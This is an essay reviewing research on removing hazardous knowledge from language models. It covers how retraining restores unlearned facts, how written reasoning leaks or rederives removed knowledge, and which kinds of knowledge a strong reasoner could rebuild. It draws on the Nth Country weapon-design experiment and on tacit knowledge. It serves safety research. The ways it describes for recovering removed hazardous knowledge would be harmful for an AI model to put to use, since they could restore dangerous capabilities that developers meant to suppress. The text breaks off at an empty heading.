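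Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes a concept or an ability. They measured how sensitive a model's error on a given body of text was to each of its weights, and how much unlearning changed that sensitivity. On TOFU, most runs with Llama and Zephyr models barely changed it. On a test of hazardous knowledge, most methods caused clear changes, which often spread to neighbouring subjects that the model was supposed to keep. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, direct preference optimisation changed the sensitivity by 8% on the target text and by 18% on the neighbouring text.

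How a model learned a fact matters too. *PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU and similar tests cover only knowledge that researchers added by fine-tuning, and that knowledge from the original training may be considerably harder or easier to remove. An earlier experiment suggests that it is harder. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose independent facts, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, so that learning some couldn't teach the model the others.

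In Deeb and Roger's experiment, retraining brought accuracy on the facts it left out back to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining, so most of the facts had stayed in the weights. They worked mainly with Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether size matters. They also tested random birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, and concluded from the comparison that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

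This weakens the case that size helps unlearning. The best evidence for that case comes from removing photographs and facts about invented authors. The models didn't learn this material in their original training, and little else depends on it.

### How much comes back after retraining

Later work has used Deeb and Roger's basic design on more than one model. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. In one test, they targeted facts about real people that the models had learned in their original training. After unlearning, they retrained each model on a tenth of these facts and tested it on the rest.

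Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on retained text. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals on target text, and KLUE concentrates on the units most closely tied to the target. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the old answers, but less strongly once they become unlikely. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly. Every method had reduced the target score to zero before retraining.

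| Method | Llama: other knowledge after unlearning | Llama: target after retraining | Qwen: other knowledge after unlearning | Qwen: target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 89 | 92 | 81 | 86 |
| Gradient difference | 81 | 48 | 69 | 26 |
| RMU | 78 | 53 | 73 | 42 |
| KLUE | 82 | 57 | 70 | 33 |
| NPO | 56 | 8 | 55 | 9 |

Qwen recovered less of the removed knowledge than Llama with three of the four methods. But the two models come from different companies and are nearly the same size, so this is weak evidence about whether stronger models relearn more. There was also almost no difference between them on TOFU after similar retraining. With RMU, the target score rose from about 14 to 88 in Llama and from about 15 to 89 in Qwen, and with gradient difference it reached 45 in both.

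The unlearning method mattered much more than the model. NPO held up best against retraining, but it also destroyed a large part of the knowledge the models were supposed to keep. The NPO-treated models still learned new tasks, such as sorting news stories, about as well as the other treated models, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to learn.

A model that knew nothing would still guess some multiple-choice questions correctly, so the scores of zero suggest that these models were avoiding the right answers. Part of the rise after retraining may therefore just be a return to guessing.

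Some knowledge came back even after retraining on 1,000 general instructions that didn't mention the target. The Llama model unlearned with gradient difference then answered 33% of the target questions, and the Qwen model answered 22%. Li and colleagues then added a defence that simulates retraining before release and trains the model to keep the target suppressed afterwards. With this defence, retraining on a tenth of the target facts brought the gradient-difference score to only 11% in Llama and 6% in Qwen, and both models kept more of their other knowledge. A newer model's unlearning might therefore last longer just because its developer used a better method.

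### Repair and return

A rising target score can also mean that retraining repaired a broken model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tracked both target knowledge and other knowledge. They worked mainly with two models, including the 6-billion-parameter Yi-6B, and for this test they removed scientific abstracts and computer code. For the first three rows below, they made 100 removal requests one after another, then retrained the model on the forgotten text. For the last row, they made 50 requests using a method that changes only the most influential weights, then retrained on unrelated text. Each cell gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining.

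| Run | Target knowledge (%) | Other knowledge (%) | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 | Repaired a broken model and restored the target |
| Gradient ascent, large steps | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | Almost none: the model stayed broken |
| NPO | 78.9 → 51.0 → 82.7 | 65.5 → 52.3 → 65.5 | Restored the target, with some general repair |
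| Selective weight changes | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 | Little return and little repair |

In the first row, the target score rises by 64 points, but the score on other knowledge also rises by 51. Much of the recovery must therefore be the model regaining its general ability to handle text. With NPO, the target score rises by 32 points and the score on other knowledge by only 13, so a larger share of the gain is specific to the target. Even that gain may not all be knowledge that survived unlearning, because retraining on the forgotten text can teach it again. Deeb and Roger, and Li and colleagues, avoided this problem by testing facts that they had left out of the retraining.

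The result in the last row is closest to what a developer would want, but other knowledge still fell by 14 points and the test was easier. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

Xu and colleagues attribute the easy recoveries to where the weights changed. A small change near the model's output can make right answers wrong while the earlier layers still represent the material much as before. They measured how far the model's internal signals had drifted from the original. After gradient ascent, the models trained with small steps had an average drift of about 10 on their scale and recovered, while those trained with large steps averaged above 100 and did not. Prompting, jailbreaks and compressing the weights did not restore any of the collapsed models, even those that further training could restore.

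They repeated some of these runs on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion, and describe the behaviour as qualitatively consistent. This is some evidence that reversibility isn't specific to one model, but it doesn't show whether recovery gets easier or harder as models get larger.

### Comparing sizes and generations

Judging unlearning only by how much knowledge returns can make models that were barely changed or badly damaged look the most secure, even when the measurement is sound. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how many points of accuracy each regained on the hazardous-knowledge test. Three methods had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to recover, and its score moved by less than 1 point. Three others had damaged the model so badly that it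 regained at most 1.2 points. The remaining five had lowered the target score without badly damaging the model, which regained between 6 and 30 points.

Models of different sizes are hard to compare because the same unlearning method can affect them very differently. RMU made almost no difference to Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. In two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion, it affected the target somewhat more than neighbouring subjects, and in Zephyr, with 7 billion, it affected neighbouring subjects at least as much as the target. If retraining had then recovered very little in the 32-billion model, this would have looked like durable forgetting. A fair comparison needs models that have lost similar amounts of target knowledge and kept similar amounts of everything else. Deeb and Roger did part of this when they compared methods, by limiting each one to a 5% loss of retained accuracy.

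None of these studies compares successive generations of one model family at the same size and with the same unlearning method. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their Qwen3 models were also much larger than the Qwen2.5 model in the same set of runs. These studies therefore don't show whether unlearning wears off faster or more slowly in each new generation.

The evidence on size alone is a little better. Rathi and Radford found that RMU became less resistant to retraining as their models grew. This supports the claim that removal protects less in larger models, but only for one unlearning method, in fairly small models, and against someone who can change the weights. Results from Krishnan and colleagues suggest the same without retraining, since their larger models stopped giving the answers but kept more of the facts than the smaller ones did.

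## Reasoning that recalls what removal left behind

The unlearning tests described so far mostly asked models to answer immediately. Reasoning first gives a model another opportunity to produce a removed fact. If it succeeds, it may have recalled residual knowledge or rederived the fact from other things it knows, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

Morse code illustrates the difference between deriving removed knowledge and recalling it. Suppose a developer removes Morse code from a model that still knows how often each English letter occurs. The model could reason that a telegraph code should give the most common letters the shortest signals, and so infer that E is a single dot. It couldn't work out that Q is dash-dash-dot-dash, because that pattern doesn't follow from anything about Q. If the model gets Q and a dozen other letters right, the code was almost certainly still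 in its weights.

If stronger models regain removed knowledge mainly by recalling it, developers can respond with better filters and deeper unlearning. More thorough removal can't stop models from rederiving the knowledge, though. To prevent that, developers would have to remove whatever the derivation starts from, such as letter frequencies, and that material usually belongs to the retain domain.

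### How reasoning helps a model remember

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. Nobody had removed knowledge from these models. The researchers asked each model two sets of 1,000 factual questions, without a search tool, and sampled 100 answers per question with reasoning on and 100 with it off. Most questions were as simple as who wrote a certain book, so they required little reasoning.

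They scored the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, averaged over all questions. A hypothetical two-question test shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance of a correct answer to question A | Chance of a correct answer to question B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Reasoning makes A's answer likelier | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
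| Reasoning brings B's answer within reach | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |

In the second row, reasoning only helps with an answer that the model would have found anyway after enough attempts, so pass@100 stays the same. In the third row, reasoning lets the model find an answer it couldn't reach before. The real results looked more like the third row. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened with more attempts. For Qwen3 on the harder set, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. An attacker would gain less than this suggests, because someone with 100 different answers still has to recognise the right one.

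Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the harder set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the easier one. More filler helped up to a point, but on the harder set results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens. When the model had many attempts, filler never matched real reasoning.

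The second mechanism is factual priming, where the model writes down related facts that help it retrieve the one it needs. With reasoning off, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then gave the model the facts from that reasoning, minus the answer, with reasoning off. It again answered correctly, but when given filler text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Nobody can deduce the tenth king's name from the first nine, so the name must have been in the weights. Across both sets of questions, giving the model such lists with reasoning off recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

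Priming makes knowledge removal harder, because the related facts that prompt recall will often be harmless ones the developer means to keep.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested more directly whether reasoning depends on what a model has stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia passages and gave 13 models the text of each passage up to a name that the model had to supply. If a model could usually supply the name without reasoning, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the same facts without the passage. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall without reasoning, but only 5–20% of the facts that it hadn't stored.

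That smaller share could include rederivation, lucky guesses and stored facts that the test missed. It probably understates how much models can rederive in a science, because the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess and needed no chain of reasoning. Still, the result suggests that much of what reasoning adds on factual questions is recall. A leaky filter or shallow unlearning may likewise leave a fact stored but hard to recall. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for those from the most-visited.

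### Stronger models may gain less

Among Gekhman and colleagues' three models, the less capable ones gained most from reasoning. The researchers think this is because a stronger model already retrieves more of what it has stored without reasoning, which leaves less for reasoning to add. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily gain more from using reasoning to recall stored knowledge, contrary to what the claim's third premise would suggest.

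Three models are a very small sample, and the measure favours weak models. It averages the percentage improvement in pass@k, with more weight on larger k. A rise from 20% to 40% counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 60% to 90% counts as 50%, even though it adds more correct answers.

Calderon and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A growing share of the errors involved facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall. Larger models in that range therefore had more stored facts that reasoning could help them recall. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

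A small gain from reasoning doesn't make a strong model safe either, because the model might immediately state a leftover fact that a weaker one reaches only after a page of reasoning. For recall, the amount of knowledge that removal leaves behind at each model size probably matters more than how well the model reasons.

### Unlearning in models that write out their reasoning

Most unlearning methods train a model to change its answers. A reasoning model also writes a long passage before the answer, and the removed facts can still appear there.

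In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors and fine-tuned a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on them. They then made it unlearn some of these authors. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but did not target its reasoning. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting scored 0.92 in the answers but only 0.08 in the reasoning, on a scale from 0 (nothing forgotten) to 1. Since the authors don't exist, the model must have been recalling their details rather than working them out from general knowledge.

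Yoon and colleagues also recovered some forgotten answers by switching the reasoning off. After four rounds of unlearning, one version of the model seemed to have forgotten everything, but its answers still closely matched the originals when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning. The unlearning had apparently suppressed the facts only in the kind of response it trained on. The researchers measured word overlap with the correct answer, which somewhat exaggerates the leak. The model scored 0.40 before it saw the invented facts, perhaps because the answers repeat words from the questions, and 0.74 after learning them.

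Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found similar leaks on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They first applied RMU, then developed R²MU, which scrambles the model's internal signals on both the target text and reasoning about it. As a safeguard, R²MU also keeps the signals on worked maths problems close to the original. An AI judge decided whether each passage of reasoning leaked. All figures are percentages.

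| Model and treatment | Correct final answers | Reasoning that leaked | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 62 | 72 | 86 |
| RMU | 31 | 20 | 86 |
| R²MU without the maths safeguard | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| R²MU | 31 | 1 | 84 |
| 14 billion parameters, original | 76 | 86 | 94 |
| RMU | 31 | 31 | 73 |
| R²MU without the maths safeguard | 31 | 1 | 26 |
| R²MU | 31 | 0 | 91 |

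After RMU, both models' final answers were close to guessing, but the larger model's reasoning leaked more often. The larger model also kept a larger share of its original leaks, 36% compared with 27% for the smaller one. This only slightly supports the claim that removal protects less in stronger models, because the comparison covers just two models from different families. The judge also counted reasoning as a leak if it added relevant knowledge or ruled out a wrong option. A model might do either with ordinary biology, so some of the leaked knowledge could have been rederived rather than recalled.

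The maths column shows that strong unlearning can damage reasoning. Without the safeguard, the smaller model could no longer solve any problems. With it, R²MU seemed to remove the leaks and keep the reasoning, but Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found that it still damaged reasoning, though more locally. When they applied R²MU to the invented authors, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of questions about the forgotten ones, typically falling into loops or fragments and never reaching an answer. A general score on other questions also fell, from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59. Older methods caused less collapse but leaked far more, with 77–90% of the answers still leaking when the task was to forget 10% of the authors.

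*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same choice between leaks and damaged reasoning in models that handle images as well as text.

As in the retraining tests, a badly damaged model can look more secure than it is. If it can't form a sentence about a subject, it can't recall or rederive the facts.

Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, avoids collapse by leaving the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts off the rest and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. On direct questions about the authors the model was meant to forget, every answer was a coherent refusal, and running time rose by about 6%. But all the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it without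 the classifier. REDaCT is therefore closer to the output filters that companies already use than to removal.

### Whether memory and reasoning come apart in the weights

The claim assumes that a developer can remove knowledge and leave general reasoning ability roughly intact. The collapses might mean the two are inseparable, or just that the methods are crude.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that memorisation and reasoning can be partly separated. Curvature is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights shift in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, it is high in directions that many of them rely on and low in directions that matter only for reciting one memorised passage. The researchers deleted the low-curvature parts of three layers in a 7-billion-parameter model,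 then compared its performance with the original's.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning survived and recitation almost disappeared. Recall of facts fell in between, with the largest losses among rarer facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed. Krishnan and colleagues likewise found that common facts were the hardest to remove by unlearning.

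The edit unexpectedly harmed the model's arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A model could therefore reason correctly and still fail to rederive removed knowledge because it makes arithmetic errors.

A much smaller experiment points the same way. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) used 30 factual questions and 30 reasoning tasks, including puzzles from linguistics olympiads. Disabling the parts of the model associated with recall sharply reduced factual accuracy but did not affect reasoning. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning impaired reasoning but not factual accuracy.

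Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found no such clean division when studying which parts of a model to protect while shrinking it. In four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mishra could not distinguish the parts that seemed specific to reasoning from those that matter for everything. Protecting the seemingly reasoning-specific parts also worked worse than protecting the generally important ones. Measurements on single neurons were mostly noise and became repeatable only for groups of about 100.

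These results may be compatible. If reasoning depends on components that the whole model shares, a developer can't remove reasoning alone, but may still be able to remove narrow memories and leave those components working. Knowledge removal requires only the ability to remove memories this way. However, none of these experiments removed a whole subject, which would include common facts as well as rare ones.

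### What would count as evidence of recall

A model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it recalled or rederived an answer, because a model may retrieve the answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers have to vary the conditions and measure how the model's success rate changes.

Recall depends on cues, such as a name or the setting in which the fact usually appears. Rewording a question is too weak a test of this dependence. Calderon and colleagues found that it made no significant difference, whereas reversing the question did. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A stricter test describes the problem completely but omits the name and the familiar setting, as researchers have done with removed algorithms. A model that can rederive the answer should still succeed, while one that relies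 on recall should do worse.

Arbitrary details are another sign that a model is recalling a method. A model that rederives the method should make some of its own choices about order, notation and names, so one that reproduces the original's choices, such as Morse code's pattern for Q, probably remembers them. The evidence can also be indirect. In an example from Li, Yao and colleagues, a model has to forget that someone lives in Japan. If its reasoning mentions that he lives in Tokyo, it has recalled the city and can infer the country, and a search for the word "Japan" would miss this.

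Researchers can also replace a model's written reasoning with meaningless filler text to test whether it recalls a removed fact or derives it. If the fact still comes back, the model didn't need to write out a derivation. It could still have done a short one internally, so the result is more convincing evidence of recall when the answer would take many steps to work out.

The most informative test for developers compares models from which the same subject has been removed with increasing thoroughness. If models are recalling leftover knowledge, they should succeed less often as audits find less of it, whereas models that rederive the knowledge should succeed about as often as before. The comparison works only if the models keep their related knowledge and their ability to reason about the subject. Otherwise, more thorough removal would also prevent rederivation, and researchers would mistake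 rederivation for recall.

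## Which missing knowledge reasoning can rebuild

If a model could recall none of the removed knowledge, its ability to rebuild that knowledge by reasoning would depend on what kind of knowledge it was. A good enough reasoner can derive a theorem from its premises, but the best temperature for a particular oven may not follow from anything the model still knows.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

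| Kind | Benign example | What rebuilding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Results that follow from retained premises | The formula for solving quadratic equations | Reasoning |
| Facts the world could have made otherwise | The mass of an electron, or the year the Eiffel Tower opened | A measurement, a record, or other facts that settle the answer |
| Choices found by trial | A bread recipe that suits a particular oven | Trials, and some way to judge each result |
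| Hands-on skill | Riding a bicycle | Practice, usually with someone to copy |

Most practical tasks need several of these at once, and some knowledge is hard to classify. In RSA, a common encryption system, the private key can be worked out from the public key by arithmetic alone. RSA is secure only because, for a long enough key, the arithmetic takes more computing power than anyone has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a general account of such cases. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom processing data by fixed rules can't add information and a theorem adds nothing to its axioms. For an observer with limited computing power, computation can create information. Deleting a theorem can therefore reduce what a model is able to do even if the model keeps every axiom, though the loss should be smaller for a stronger reasoner.

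A builder can calculate the rough length of an open organ pipe from physics, by dividing the speed of sound by twice the frequency of the note. Trial and error is needed only for the final adjustment, when the builder trims a pipe cut a little too long until it sounds right.

Machines can also replace some hands-on skill over time. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so laboratory staff now only need to learn to use the machine.

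### Why thought alone can't supply some facts

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have worked out from seeing that water was clear and flowed that he would drown in it.

A similar argument applies to any reasoner. If everything a model has kept would be the same whether the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 or 1891, the same reasoning would give the same answer in both cases, and that answer would be wrong in at least one of them. Longer reasoning doesn't help, because nothing the model has kept distinguishes the two cases. The model can still guess, and it may guess well if one year is more likely than the other.

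However, the text left after filtering usually does distinguish them. Hume's Adam had no experience, whereas a language model has trained on a large part of what people have written. A filter might delete every page that gives the Eiffel Tower's opening year but keep one saying it opened for a world's fair marking the centenary of the French Revolution. The Revolution began in 1789, so the model only has to add a hundred years. No similar clue gives the number of rivets in the tower, which even a good engineer could only estimate.

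Scientific facts can also constrain one another tightly. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern of the known elements to predict an undiscovered metal with a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the metal, gallium, four years later and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested purifying the sample, and Lecoq de Boisbaudran then measured 5.9. But Mendeleev could predict only that the melting point, which is just under 30°C, would be low. In principle the melting point follows from quantum physics, so it is a borderline case between a derivable result and a fact that someone has to measure.

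Removing a fact therefore protects less when a task needs only a rough answer. Predicting that gallium has a low melting point would be enough to rule it out for a saucepan, but not to calibrate a thermometer with it.

The people who first discovered all of this knowledge had experiments as well as reasoning, and even Mendeleev reasoned from decades of other chemists' measurements. Their success therefore doesn't show that a sufficiently intelligent model could rediscover the knowledge by thinking alone.

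### How much trial and error reasoning saves

When the knowledge a model retains narrows the options but doesn't identify the right one, someone has to test those that remain. Suppose a bread recipe has ten unknown settings, such as the oven temperature and the rising time. Each has four options, and only one combination makes good bread, so there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations to try. If reasoning rules out half the options for each setting, 2^10, or 1,024, remain. If the baker can test each setting separately, 40 trials are enough even without ruling anything out first, because each setting needs at most four.

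| What the baker has | Most trials needed | Time at one loaf a day |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on the whole loaf only | 1,048,576 | about 2,900 years |
| The same, after reasoning halves the options | 1,024 | 2.8 years |
| A separate verdict on each setting | 40 | 40 days |
| Separate verdicts and halved options | 20 | 20 days |

These figures hold only if exactly one combination works and the verdicts are reliable. If a thousand combinations made good bread, the baker would find one after about a thousand random tries on average, without any reasoning. The figure of 1,024 also requires that reasoning never rules out the right option. If it kept the right option 95% of the time for each setting, the right combination would be among the 1,024 only 60% of the time. The figure of 40 holds only if the settings don't affect one another, but in real baking they do, since dough rises faster in a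 warm kitchen.

Separate feedback saves far more than halving the options does. A stronger model might help a baker get that feedback by designing tests that isolate one setting, or by working out what probably went wrong when a loaf comes out dense and pale. But somebody still has to bake the loaves and describe them. That limit matters much less in software, where a model with the right tools can run the trials itself.

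### Why protection could fall abruptly

If the missing knowledge follows from what the model has kept, the main obstacle to rebuilding it is a mistake in the reasoning. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a derivation of *n* steps correctly with probability *p*^*n*.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
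| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

With 20 steps, improving reliability per step from 80% to 90% raises the success rate by only 11 points, but improving it from 90% to 99% raises the success rate by 70. Suppose an otherwise identical model that kept the knowledge remembers the result and succeeds 95% of the time, however well it reasons. Removal then lowers the success rate by 83 points at 90% reliability, but by only 13 points at 99%. A developer who tested only the weaker model would see removal working well and could badly overestimate how much it would protect the next model.

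The formula assumes that every step is necessary and equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. A model that caught and fixed half its mistakes would go from 90% to 95% per step, which roughly triples its success rate on 20 steps. Even at 90% per step, ten independent attempts at all 20 steps would include at least one success 73% of the time. Retrying helps only if the model can tell which attempt succeeded, as it often can with a proof or a computer program.

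The opposite can happen when some steps are much harder than others. If a model gets each of 19 steps right 99% of the time but the twentieth only 10% of the time, it completes the derivation about 8% of the time, and making the easy steps more reliable barely helps. A subject also contains derivations of many lengths. Models would manage the short ones first, so average protection across the subject should fall more gradually than protection for any single result. Experiments in which models try to reinvent removed algorithms provide some measured success rates to compare with these hypothetical ones.

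A missing fact that reasoning can't supply limits how often a model can succeed. If the task also requires one choice among four equally likely options, and nobody can check the choice, even a model that reasons flawlessly will succeed only 25% of the time. With two such choices, the limit is about 6%. Better reasoning could then sharply reduce protection, but would still leave it well above zero.

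### A secret design from public sources

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California ran an experiment on people that was similar to removing knowledge from a model. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire nuclear weapons. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined in 1965. They had computing support but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions could give them a hint. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, with a design on paper and a "hypothetical test", without building anything.

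The laboratory called the experiment a success, but the government has blacked out most of the evidence. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the surviving text supports such a strong conclusion. In the readable parts of the laboratory's critique, its calculations disagree with two of the physicists' figures, and the critique describes confidence in the predicted yield as unwarranted. One of the physicists later recalled a senior colleague telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Records released since 2012 make it clearer that the laboratory told officials the design was workable, but they do not show how it reached that judgement.

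If the laboratory was right, able people who keep the underlying science can rebuild much of a secret design without seeing it. But this group could also look up measurements in a large technical literature, some of which a thoroughly filtered model might have lost. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew that a bomb was possible. A filtered model would probably know this too, because any ordinary history of the twentieth century mentions the bomb.

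Ability seems to have mattered as well. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the experiment's supervisor suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. That fits the idea that stronger reasoners can rebuild more of the missing knowledge, but it is one man's opinion about one team. The design also relied on a country having factories and several hundred staff. A model that can't handle materials could match at most what the physicists did on paper.

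### Skill that nobody has written down

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the remaining work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people have not fully put into words and perhaps can't. Apprentices learn it by working alongside someone who has it. If a generation passes without apprentices, the knowledge may die out, and later engineers would have to reinvent the technology even if they had all the documents.

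The study drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes. According to the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for about 40 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because the engineering had proved much harder than the physicists expected. The Soviet team worked from a spy's detailed description of the American design and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also had to produce the materials, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. An American official reportedly said of a later programme that having a step-by-step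 design doesn't guarantee success on the first try.

The interviews also suggest why experience was so hard to replace. Designers said that even their best computer models were approximations, which they had to adjust against real tests. But a test mostly showed the combined result of everything in it, so they often couldn't tell which part of the model was wrong.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge evidence against their view. As far as they could tell, every later country's first test succeeded, which is surprising if skill has to pass from person to person. They also accept that a newcomer can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is, that staff can bring relevant skills from civilian industry, and that a cruder design might require less skill. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely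 to fail early on.

The unfiltered twin also lacks most of this skill, because neither model can learn from text what nobody has written down. Removal therefore takes away almost none of it and provides almost no protection here for better reasoning to weaken. The difficulty of practical work protects against both models equally, as long as their users lack the skill themselves.

Removal can still take away the practical experience that people have recorded, such as troubleshooting notes and the settings that finally worked. The unfiltered twin could pass this advice on to someone with a laboratory, while a filtered model would have great difficulty working it out without running the trials. As models improve, a filter aimed at such records might therefore stay useful for longer than one aimed at general principles. But the filter would first have to find these records, which may be scattered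 through a lot of ordinary technical writing.

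## Stored knowledge and reasoning in human experts

Psychologists have tested how ability and knowledge together affect performance in studies of thousands of people, compared with three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. More able people learn faster, and they often perform somewhat better than others who know as much. There is much less evidence that ability can make up for missing knowledge.

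### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence has two main parts, and he and John Horn developed the theory in the 1960s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. In a typical test, a person sees a pattern of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes it. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person acquires through experience, which psychologists measure with tests of vocabulary and general information. Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while crystallized intelligence can keep growing for decades.

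According to Cattell's investment theory, people use their reasoning ability, or fluid intelligence, to learn, so what they know depends partly on how able they were when they learned it and partly on schooling, effort and interest. Phillip Ackerman extended the idea to adults in 1996, arguing that much of an adult's intelligence is specialised knowledge from work and hobbies, which standard tests hardly cover. For example, a cardiologist and a tax lawyer may get the same score on a vocabulary test but be unable to do each other's work.

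A model after knowledge removal is a bit like an adult who has lost one speciality but kept their fluid intelligence. Psychologists can't create such a person, so the evidence comes from comparing people who differ in ability and knowledge. Many of these studies measure working memory capacity, which is how much information someone can hold in mind while using it. According to Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle, this capacity strongly predicts fluid intelligence, so it is a reasonable proxy.

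### Three ways they could combine

*Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance* (Hahn and Kellogg, 2018) sets out three hypotheses. Ability and knowledge may have independent effects. Knowledge may compensate for low ability, so that ability matters less among experts. Or more able people may get more out of what they know. The scores below are invented.

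| Hypothesis | Less able: novice, expert | More able: novice, expert | What knowledge adds: less able, more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent effects | 20, 50 | 40, 70 | 30, 30 |
| Compensation | 20, 60 | 50, 70 | 40, 20 |
| Rich get richer | 20, 40 | 30, 80 | 20, 50 |

The last column is the human counterpart of the protection gap. Psychologists usually ask whether ability matters less among experts. In the compensation row it does, since ability is worth 30 points to novices and only 10 to experts. Knowledge must then also be worth less to people with more ability, because both comparisons use the same four numbers. Studies of whether expertise cancels out ability therefore also test whether the value of knowledge shrinks as ability rises, which the claim about removal predicts.

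### Chess boards and ball games

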